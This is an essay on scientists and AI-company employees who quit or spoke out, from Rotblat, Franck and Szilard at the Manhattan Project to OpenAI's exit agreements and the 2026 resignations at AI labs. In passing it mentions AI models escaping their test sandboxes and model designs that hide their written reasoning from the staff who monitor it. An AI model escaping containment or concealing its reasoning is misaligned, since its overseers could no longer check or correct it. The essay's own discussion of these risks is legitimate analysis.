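*Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) was Rotblat's first public explanation of why he had worked on the bomb and why he gave it up. When he moved from Warsaw to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick, he already suspected that splitting uranium atoms could make a bomb possible. In a 1989 interview (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), he recalled asking his old professor in Warsaw whether he should work on the bomb. The professor wouldn't decide for him, but said he would not do such work himself.

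Germany overran Poland a few weeks later, while Rotblat's wife Tola was still in Warsaw. That autumn he proposed the research to Chadwick. According to the 1985 essay, he justified it as deterrence. If Germany's enemies also had the bomb, they could threaten to retaliate, and Hitler would not dare to use his. Rotblat never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany. The Liverpool experiments helped show that a bomb was feasible. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, the British report that drew on them helped persuade the United States to build one.

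Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. That March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging, and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat was shocked that the Americans meant to betray an ally. His versions of the remark differ. In the essay he doesn't vouch for the exact words. In the 1989 interview Groves calls this one purpose of the project, while *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) quotes a version in which it is the whole purpose. The difference matters because Groves could have seen a post-war use for the bomb and still sincerely wanted it as a defence against Germany.

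Rotblat stayed for another nine months. During that time the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned him that the bomb could lead to an arms race between East and West. The size of the American effort also convinced him that Germany, in the middle of a war, could not match it. Then Chadwick told him that, according to Allied intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat dated this conversation to October 1944, and the Department of Energy dates it to November. The news removed his only reason for being there, and he asked to go home.

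### The conditions for leaving

Chadwick disagreed with Rotblat and warned that the Americans would take his request to leave badly. When Chadwick passed it on, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to Britain, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat admits that there was a little truth in this "load of rubbish". He had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe to help her through some private trouble, and the visits broke a security rule even though Chadwick had given permission. But the agents had invented conversations and given them dates, and Rotblat could prove that he had been elsewhere. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

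He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, Tola, which was at least partly true. She had last written to him in December 1939. In 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her in the Belzec extermination camp, according to the museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box containing all his research notes and letters had disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. According to Lamperti, Rotblat had promised to have no further contact with his former colleagues, and he heard about Hiroshima from the news. American investigators had dropped the spying charge against him in 1944, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states in a short biography that the United States kept him out until 1964 because of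 it.

### Was conscience his only motive?

Most of the evidence about Rotblat's motives comes from Rotblat himself, who published his account forty years after he left the project. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, calls the story more complicated than it seems. Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, agrees, though he thinks the real circumstances were "no less noble" than those Rotblat described.

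Rotblat also had personal reasons to return to Europe. He wanted news of his wife, and he had refused British citizenship because he intended to go back to Poland after the war. He had a good job to go to in Liverpool, where Chadwick wanted him to help revive the department. Chadwick thought he had more experience with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, than anyone then in England. Even so, Lyman (2012), in *Rotblat's pursuit of nuclear peace*, a review of Brown's biography, concludes that moral qualms were clearly a major motive, which seems the fairest reading. Rotblat's mixed motives don't make his decision any less right, but they make it weaker evidence that conscience alone will move a scientist to quit.

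### Why his colleagues stayed

Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and he asks in the essay why they didn't leave when he did. The reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and they thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others believed that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists were a minority, and that most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

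Rotblat's judgement of his colleagues is harsh, given that he was not allowed to discuss the question with them once he had announced that he was leaving. It doesn't fit Robert Wilson well, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked. Wilson came from a pacifist Quaker background and organised meetings at Los Alamos about what the bomb would do to civilisation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him that the world had to see the weapon before it could learn to control it. Wilson later regretted staying. According to Lamperti, he wrote that stopping had not even occurred to him when Germany surrendered, and that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists to leave. Rotblat had left Wilson's own group, but Wilson didn't know that he had gone for that reason.

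A forum post, *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, suggests avoiding Wilson's regret by writing down, ideally before starting a project, the circumstances in which one would want to leave it. Rotblat more or less had such a condition, because he believed that only a German bomb could justify an Allied one. Wilson joined for much the same reason but never treated it as a test of whether to stay.

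### The Franck Report

The most organised objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later James Franck and six colleagues at the laboratory, including Szilard, answered with a report written mostly by Eugene Rabinowitch.

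*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly on grounds of American security. Scientists in other countries knew the basic physics, so the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. Once others had the bomb, the country would be unusually exposed to surprise attack because so much of its population and industry were concentrated in a few cities. Only an international agreement with real inspections could prevent such an attack, and other governments would hardly trust a country that had built the bomb in secret and dropped it on a city without warning. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb, provided the United Nations and the American public approved.

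The report also argued that if no agreement was possible, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, so the country should delay revealing it and use the time to extend its lead. An early surprise attack would therefore be a mistake whether or not an agreement was possible.

Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a covering note complaining that the report ignored the lives a quick end to the war would save. This wasn't quite fair, because the report does mention American lives and suggests that the loss of other countries' trust might outweigh them. But it gives no figures for either. Compton also argued that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. He, Oppenheimer and two other physicists advised the Interim Committee on 16 June that they saw "no acceptable alternative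 to direct military use".

By then Franck had taken the report to Washington, hoping to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant, and nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a soundproof wall surrounded the scientists, because they could write or talk to Washington but never got a reaction. Officials were so angry about the report that they inked out sentences in every copy.

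### Szilard's petition

Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the project, since he wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 urging the United States to pursue the bomb. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum of his concerns to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman. Szilard then drafted a petition, and its 3 July version asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* records that 59 people in Chicago signed that version. In a cover letter sent to colleagues at other sites on 4 July, Szilard wrote that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that scientists on the project would have far less excuse for keeping silent.

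Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had still refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to consider the moral responsibilities before deciding. It conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight the war, and that the country might in some circumstances have to resort to them.

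Seventy people, including Szilard, signed this version in Chicago. They included the physicist Eugene Wigner, but also junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. The museum counts another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, where the military stopped the petition because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller meant to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

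Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels. The museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who didn't send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Like the Thiokol engineers' warning about the O-rings, the petition got no further than an official who disagreed with it. Because Szilard followed the rules, Groves could delay a complaint about his own project.

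Groves also looked for grounds to punish Szilard. He wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser for help. The museum places the letter after the bombings, while *On July 4, 1945* dates it to the day after Szilard finished his first version of the petition. Groves found nothing he could use. The less famous signatories had less protection, and few of them worked on weapons again. Many could not get security clearance, while others no longer wanted such work. Two government lists from after the war sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, and he's probably right, though their purpose isn't written on them.

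### What leaving and petitioning changed

Neither leaving nor petitioning had any visible effect on how the project built the bomb or how the government used it. Rotblat (2001) writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the pace of work did not slacken even after Germany's defeat. Truman might well have rejected Szilard's petition if he had read it, since the government's scientific advisers had recommended the opposite.

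The petitioners also had little to bargain with. As they acknowledged in the petition, the Army already had atomic bombs, so they couldn't have prevented an attack by refusing to work. Scientists had far more power in 1944, when Los Alamos was still struggling to make one of its two bomb designs work. If a large group of them had walked out with Rotblat, they might have delayed the bomb. But most of them still feared that Germany would build one first, and the project did not share its intelligence about Germany with them. Rotblat knew more only because Chadwick had told him.

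Leaving and petitioning both mattered more after the war. Franck's committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Rabinowitch edited until he died in 1973. Other scientists from the project formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. In Britain, Rotblat helped found a similar association and switched to medical physics.

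In 1955 Rotblat signed a manifesto by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell against nuclear war. It led to a conference in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, discussed nuclear weapons. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had worked out the agenda, and Szilard took part. Lyman credits the conferences that followed with helping to lay the groundwork for several arms-control agreements, including the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012) judges that Rotblat influenced governments, although Pugwash was sometimes poorly led. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

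Rotblat's resignation did little to bring about Pugwash. Russell asked him to chair the press conference that launched the manifesto because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He therefore owed part of his influence to having joined the project, and the public didn't know why he had left. Szilard and Rabinowitch, who had stayed and objected, also attended the Pugwash conference.

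### Replaceability and George the chemist

Rotblat's departure seems to support the replaceability argument, that one person's leaving changes little. By the same argument, an insider has a reason to stay if their replacement would be more enthusiastic or less careful, because leaving would then make matters worse.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example of this possibility in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go on whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the work forward faster.

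A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, seems bound to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive a little later. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and traces it to the idea that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. On this view, it makes no basic difference to George whether he or his rival develops the weapons. George has to add up the results, which depend partly on what his rival wants. If the rival is keen enough, George must give up one of the convictions around which he has built his life.

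Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between what a person does and what he most deeply cares about. He argues that someone who treats his own convictions as one more thing to weigh against the benefits no longer really has any. His objection doesn't depend on the guilt George would feel, because a consequentialist could count that guilt as a harm and tell George to get over it if the benefits were large enough.

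Consequentialists reply that George's integrity matters much less than the lives of the people the weapons might kill. If his taking the job would save some of them, they could reasonably object to dying for the sake of his convictions. Consequentialists also argue that people can be deeply committed to terrible causes, so an act isn't justified merely because it expresses someone's convictions. The philosopher Peter Railton adds that a consequentialist needn't calculate before every decision. Someone who firmly refuses to make weapons may do more good over a lifetime than someone who reconsiders whenever a colleague offers a clever argument.

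Another reply is that the colleague's forecast leaves out the other job the rival would have to give up and the useful work George could do elsewhere. The physicist Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos partly because he thought his work on radar mattered more for winning the war, and Lamperti thinks he was right. Refusals also add up. Lise Meitner and Max Born would have nothing to do with the bomb, according to Marnham in *Shadow of the Bomb*. A project can easily replace one such person, but if enough of the best people refuse, it has to hire weaker ones.

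Another weakness in the case for taking the job is that it depends on George doing less for the laboratory than his rival would. If he works as well as he can, much of the benefit disappears, but if he holds back on purpose, he is carrying out a covert slowdown. Anyone who recommends the job for this reason is also recommending a covert slowdown.

### What Rotblat's silent exit shows

The project carried on without Rotblat, so his replaceability gave him little reason either to leave or to stay. If George refuses his job, a more dangerous man will take it, but nothing suggests that Rotblat's departure had that effect. Nor was Rotblat restraining the project from inside. A consequentialist could therefore approve of his leaving because he did something better with his time.

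Williams's account explains more of what Rotblat did. Rotblat had agreed to build a bomb for one purpose, and once that purpose lapsed, he would have been working only for the purposes of people like Groves. By leaving, he refused to let them decide what his work was for. But this was a more modest act than George's refusal, because Rotblat had already helped show that a bomb was possible. He said in the 1989 interview that he felt a special responsibility because he believed he had been the first to start the work in Britain. Resigning couldn't undo what he had already contributed, which helps explain why he spent so much of his life campaigning against the bomb.

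Integrity explains the silence less well. The reason Rotblat gave for leaving was at best half the truth, and an account of integrity that concerns only his own part in the project does little to settle what he owed the people who stayed. Consequentialists can object to the silence more directly. Rotblat's skills were replaceable, but few people at Los Alamos knew what he knew about Germany, and a colleague like Wilson might have acted on it if told.

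But Rotblat had strong reasons to keep quiet. If he had spoken out, he would have defied a wartime security order while the authorities still held a dossier alleging that he was a spy. They might have locked him up before he persuaded anyone, and Oppenheimer had arguments for continuing that did not depend on Germany. It's hard to blame Rotblat for agreeing to stay silent. His silence suited Groves very well, though, because the project could lose a physicist without anyone having to answer his objection.

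## Resigning in order to speak: OpenAI in 2024

When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he agreed to keep his reasons secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to make a similar promise when he resigned in April 2024. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company, and he understood that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. The company dropped the demand the next month, six days after the press first reported it. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies then asked for broader freedom to warn the public, including by revealing confidential information as a last resort.

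### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that gave them a share of its profits. Employees earned the units over time, and those already earned were called "vested". Companies don't normally threaten to take vested equity back. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called OpenAI's threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

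OpenAI's control over the units began with a contract that required employees to sign a "general release" when they left. The term usually means that two sides give up their legal claims against each other, so even someone who read the contract closely had little reason to worry. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for the news site Vox, found that the release also forbade departing employees to criticise OpenAI, recruit its staff or interfere with its business, and required them to keep the agreement secret.

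A separation letter then required anyone with vested units to sign "within 60 days in order to retain such Units", according to Vox's report, which the blogger Hasnain quotes. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

Employees who signed the agreement could never criticise OpenAI, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed, without breaking it, according to a passage by Piper that the software developer Willison quotes. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that traces such agreements back to at least 2017, adds that signatories became personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. Those who refused to sign could lose all their units. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the events where they sold units, so even those who kept their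 units had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The secrecy made it hard for outsiders to interpret anyone's silence. William Saunders, who had managed a small team studying the inner workings of language models, resigned on 15 February 2024, according to his forum profile as William_S. When people online asked him why, he answered "no comment", and they could not tell whether he had no complaint or was afraid to make one. Saunders later wrote in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who stayed, and that the agreement destroyed his remaining trust in the company. He was especially worried about the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advised on whether a model was safe to release, because OpenAI could have fired a member who dissented and then pressed that person into a contract that stopped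 them from telling the public or the government.

### What Kokotajlo refused

Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022, hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its models improved. In 2023 he told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman agreed but little changed.

When he resigned, Kokotajlo told the company that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. TIME reports that he stood to lose about $2 million in equity. In a forum discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

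He risked the money for the right to criticise OpenAI. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he had no right to publish the company's secrets.

Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it and didn't yet know what he wanted to say. Someone who judges acts by their results might argue that he should have signed and given the money to a good cause. Another participant reasonably replied that a non-disparagement agreement would have ruled him out of leading roles in AI policy, where his work could do more good than the money. His refusal also helped in a way he could hardly have counted on, by giving reporters a named person who had turned the agreement down, when most people who had signed it could not even admit that it existed.

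### How OpenAI backed down

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Gizmodo reports that he also said he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. One, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, which gave that company sweeping power over former employees' units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay, but he had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language. An executive can sign incorporation papers without reading every clause, but it's harder to believe that nobody senior understood a rule printed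 in the letters that departing staff received.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry" for changing the language so late. Quartz reported that OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual clauses, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed critics quiet.

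The memo also covered Kokotajlo, so he seems to have kept his equity, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign. OpenAI says it never took vested equity from anyone. If that's true, the threat kept people quiet for years even though the company never carried it out.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

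The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and that governments can require them to share only some of it. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but their confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

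1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected.
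4. They would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third principle would let an engineer tell a newspaper that a model had escaped its test environment, but not how the company had trained it. The fourth principle also covers confidential information and does not repeat the exception for trade secrets. The signatories accepted that employees should reveal no more than necessary and, once a company had created an adequate anonymous process, should use it first. Until then, employees would remain free to go to the public.

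Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous. He thought a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to talk about those meetings later.

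Achiam's prediction is plausible, and the harm would be real, since a safety researcher who is left out of discussions can't notice the danger. But his alternative also has a drawback, because without documents or test results, a former employee's warning is mostly opinion, and a company can answer it with another opinion. Under the letter's terms, companies could at least limit disclosure by building a channel that their staff trusted. But the letter didn't specify who decides whether the channel has failed, and if each employee decides alone, the most alarmed one determines what becomes public.

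Nanda said he had nothing specific to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build such powerful technology should have to earn the public's trust, and that protecting employees who speak up was a first step.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wanted the company to guard its secrets more carefully. The team studied how to control future AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 for allegedly leaking information.

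Aschenbrenner told his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said he had written a memo warning that the company's defences against foreign espionage, particularly by China, were too weak to protect its models and research methods. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. The human resources department gave him a formal warning for this and told him worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

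The alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had first removed the sensitive parts. According to him, the only confidential detail OpenAI could point to was a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which the team had already discussed in public. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and of talking to outsiders about policy in ways it disliked. OpenAI later denied that the security concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

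Both accounts could be partly true. Aschenbrenner did share a document, and most of what is known about the conversations behind his dismissal comes from him. The accounts differ mainly on whether OpenAI would have fired a less troublesome employee for sharing the same document. Aschenbrenner said such sharing was normal there. He had also declined to sign the letter in which most staff demanded the board's resignation after it briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

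If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI punished him for using the channel that De George thinks a whistleblower should exhaust before going outside the company. Even if he is wrong, the case shows a problem with vague confidentiality rules. If many employees share documents with outside researchers and the rules arguably forbid it, a company can choose to enforce them only against people it wants to get rid of.

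He was close to receiving equity worth nearly a million dollars when OpenAI fired him. He said the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and that he refused.

### What had changed by 2026

Worried staff left both before and after OpenAI changed its exit terms. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in mid-May 2024, shortly before the change, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024.

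Former employees became an important source of evidence about OpenAI. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, which used insiders' accounts, legal documents and press coverage to question the company's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025). Legislators later passed protections for some employees who report catastrophic risks.

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. Coleman says in *The OpenAI Whistleblower* that more than a million people read its scenario *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. In July 2026 the group published a plan for the United States and China to wait until 2040 before building AI that far surpasses people. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe on the current path at 70%. His willingness to lose $2 million is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't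 show that his estimate is right.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has brought back the old exit terms, although it's hard to be certain without seeing its current paperwork. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other researchers that autumn, and about a week later the three criticised the dismissals in an open letter. At Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the equity was pay he had not yet earned.

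A company's managers can ignore criticism even when people are free to voice it. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack told The New York Times that the company added no security measures in response.

### When does a promise of secrecy give way?

The promise OpenAI demanded from departing staff had very little moral force. Knowing that a former employee distrusts the company's leaders doesn't help anyone steal a model or copy a research method. OpenAI also obtained the promise by threatening to take back earned pay, after hiding the terms behind an ordinary legal phrase. Defamation law already protected the company from damaging lies. And because the agreement was secret, outsiders could mistake signers' silence for approval.

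A promise to protect confidential information deserves more respect. Employees usually make it freely when they join, and their colleagues rely on it when speaking openly around them. In the forum discussion about Kokotajlo, one participant said he had signed such agreements with OpenAI at least three times, once just to attend an event, and saw nothing wrong with them.

Even so, a promise between two parties can't remove their duties to everyone else. Therapists also promise confidentiality, and their patients have a stronger claim to it than most companies do. But in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the victim, even if this means breaking confidentiality. The position of an insider at an AI company is less clear, because the probability of harm is usually disputed and the potential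 victims could be anyone. Still, the comparison suggests that an insider should disclose only what others need to know to be safe, just as a therapist may warn the victim but has no excuse for publishing the patient's file.

Saunders asks who should make decisions that put the whole world at risk. He recommends principles that would still work well if the person following them turned out to be mistaken. One is to seek authority for such decisions from as broad and legitimate a group as possible, including people with no money or power at stake. Another is not to impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. He also advises against giving power to people nobody can hold accountable.

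These principles leave some room for secrecy. Saunders accepts that consulting more people can let information reach an enemy, but he denies that this is a "trump card". He thinks anyone who gives this reason for secrecy should be able to describe a specific threat, based on current intelligence. They could also consult outsiders about hypothetical cases in advance, without revealing what the project has achieved. He criticises the Manhattan Project for keeping its work secret from most of Congress, although it had as good a reason for secrecy as any project could.

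The case for keeping secrets is strongest when disclosure would spread the danger. If Aschenbrenner was right about espionage, an employee who published OpenAI's research methods would give a foreign government information it might otherwise steal. A less careful company could use the same information to catch up, leaving less time to make the technology safe. Even a general statement can help a competitor by showing that a method works. Similarly, the Army stopped Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed. A single employee can make a disclosure that nobody can reverse, so the unilateralist's curse applies to leaking technical secrets almost as much as to sabotage.

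Saunders's requirement of a specific threat is therefore too strict for some kinds of information. A company shouldn't have to identify a particular thief before it can protect the files of a finished model or the details of a security flaw it hasn't fixed. But his standard seems right for test results and broken safety commitments. Rivals can't do much with the news that a model escaped its sandbox in several runs and that managers still plan to train a stronger version. If the company and the responsible authorities have ignored this, an insider's promise of confidentiality should not prevent disclosure. Information that could help someone build or steal a dangerous system should go only to people who can keep it secret and act on it.

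Some facts about a model's design belong in both groups. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read it to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and the two colleagues OpenAI dismissed with him had warned inside the company that new designs might hide more of this reasoning. If an employee tells the public that a particular model hides more of its reasoning, she also tells rivals something about how it works. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking its designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. They deny it, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to the press. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said they had found "a significant breach of trust" but did not say what it was.

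Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, reserved judgement on the dismissals but thought the law probably shouldn't protect employees who disclose information to private outsiders. This is a sensible default for trade secrets, because a private group may be unable to protect them or to make the company change course. It works less well when a company has asked outsiders to check its safety, as OpenAI had asked METR to do after the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, a technical contact for that investigation, says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Employees in his position need to know beforehand what they may share.

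Mikita Balesni, another of the three, had tried to warn about hidden reasoning without revealing OpenAI's designs. He wrote a proposal for all companies to avoid designs that hide reasoning, and says he removed company secrets before sending it to Greenblatt. This resembles Saunders's suggestion of consulting outsiders about hypothetical cases, and it's probably the best way to raise a danger that is also a trade secret. But outsiders can't tell from a general proposal whether a particular company is following it. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its internal systems, it told its employees not to share model architectures, because it thought these details were especially likely to leak. METR therefore can't count on seeing the design choices that most worried Balesni.

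Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default for insiders who see bad decisions go uncorrected and can't hold anyone accountable. His own time at OpenAI gives a reason to hesitate. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models, didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model that posed a "Critical" risk, the highest level. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued against releasing such models, and OpenAI committed not to do so unless it could first reduce the risk. By August 2024, many, and perhaps all, of the people who had spoken up had left the company.

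## Leaving, staying and acting together: the AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026, people at several AI companies who feared much the same outcome responded in different ways. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed a letter asking the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly explained why. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety research there, agreed with much of his warning and stayed.

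### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and specialised in pretraining rather than safety. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which developers feed it huge amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. A friend tried to talk him out of pretraining because it could endanger the world, but Coxon assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if they needed one.

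Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026, believing it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he grew more worried after incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. He took his concerns to his bosses and considered a safety role, but concluded that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race". He resigned on 8 September.

In a post on X, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's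 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate given the pressure on it.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he gave away no secrets and only said publicly what researchers say privately. His warning was therefore much harder to check than Lochridge's report on Titan, which listed defects that any engineer could inspect.

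He left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he still held equity in OpenAI, one of the two companies he was criticising. In November he pledged to donate his equity, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), answered Coxon the same night. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces the post but introduces it as a warning about this decade, though "the next decade" most naturally means the next ten years. Hubinger's figure is a minimum, and he gave no calculation for it.

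Other researchers have given similar numbers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something as severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about people losing control of AI. The two estimates are inconsistent, since a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but that their numbers depend a lot on the wording of the question.

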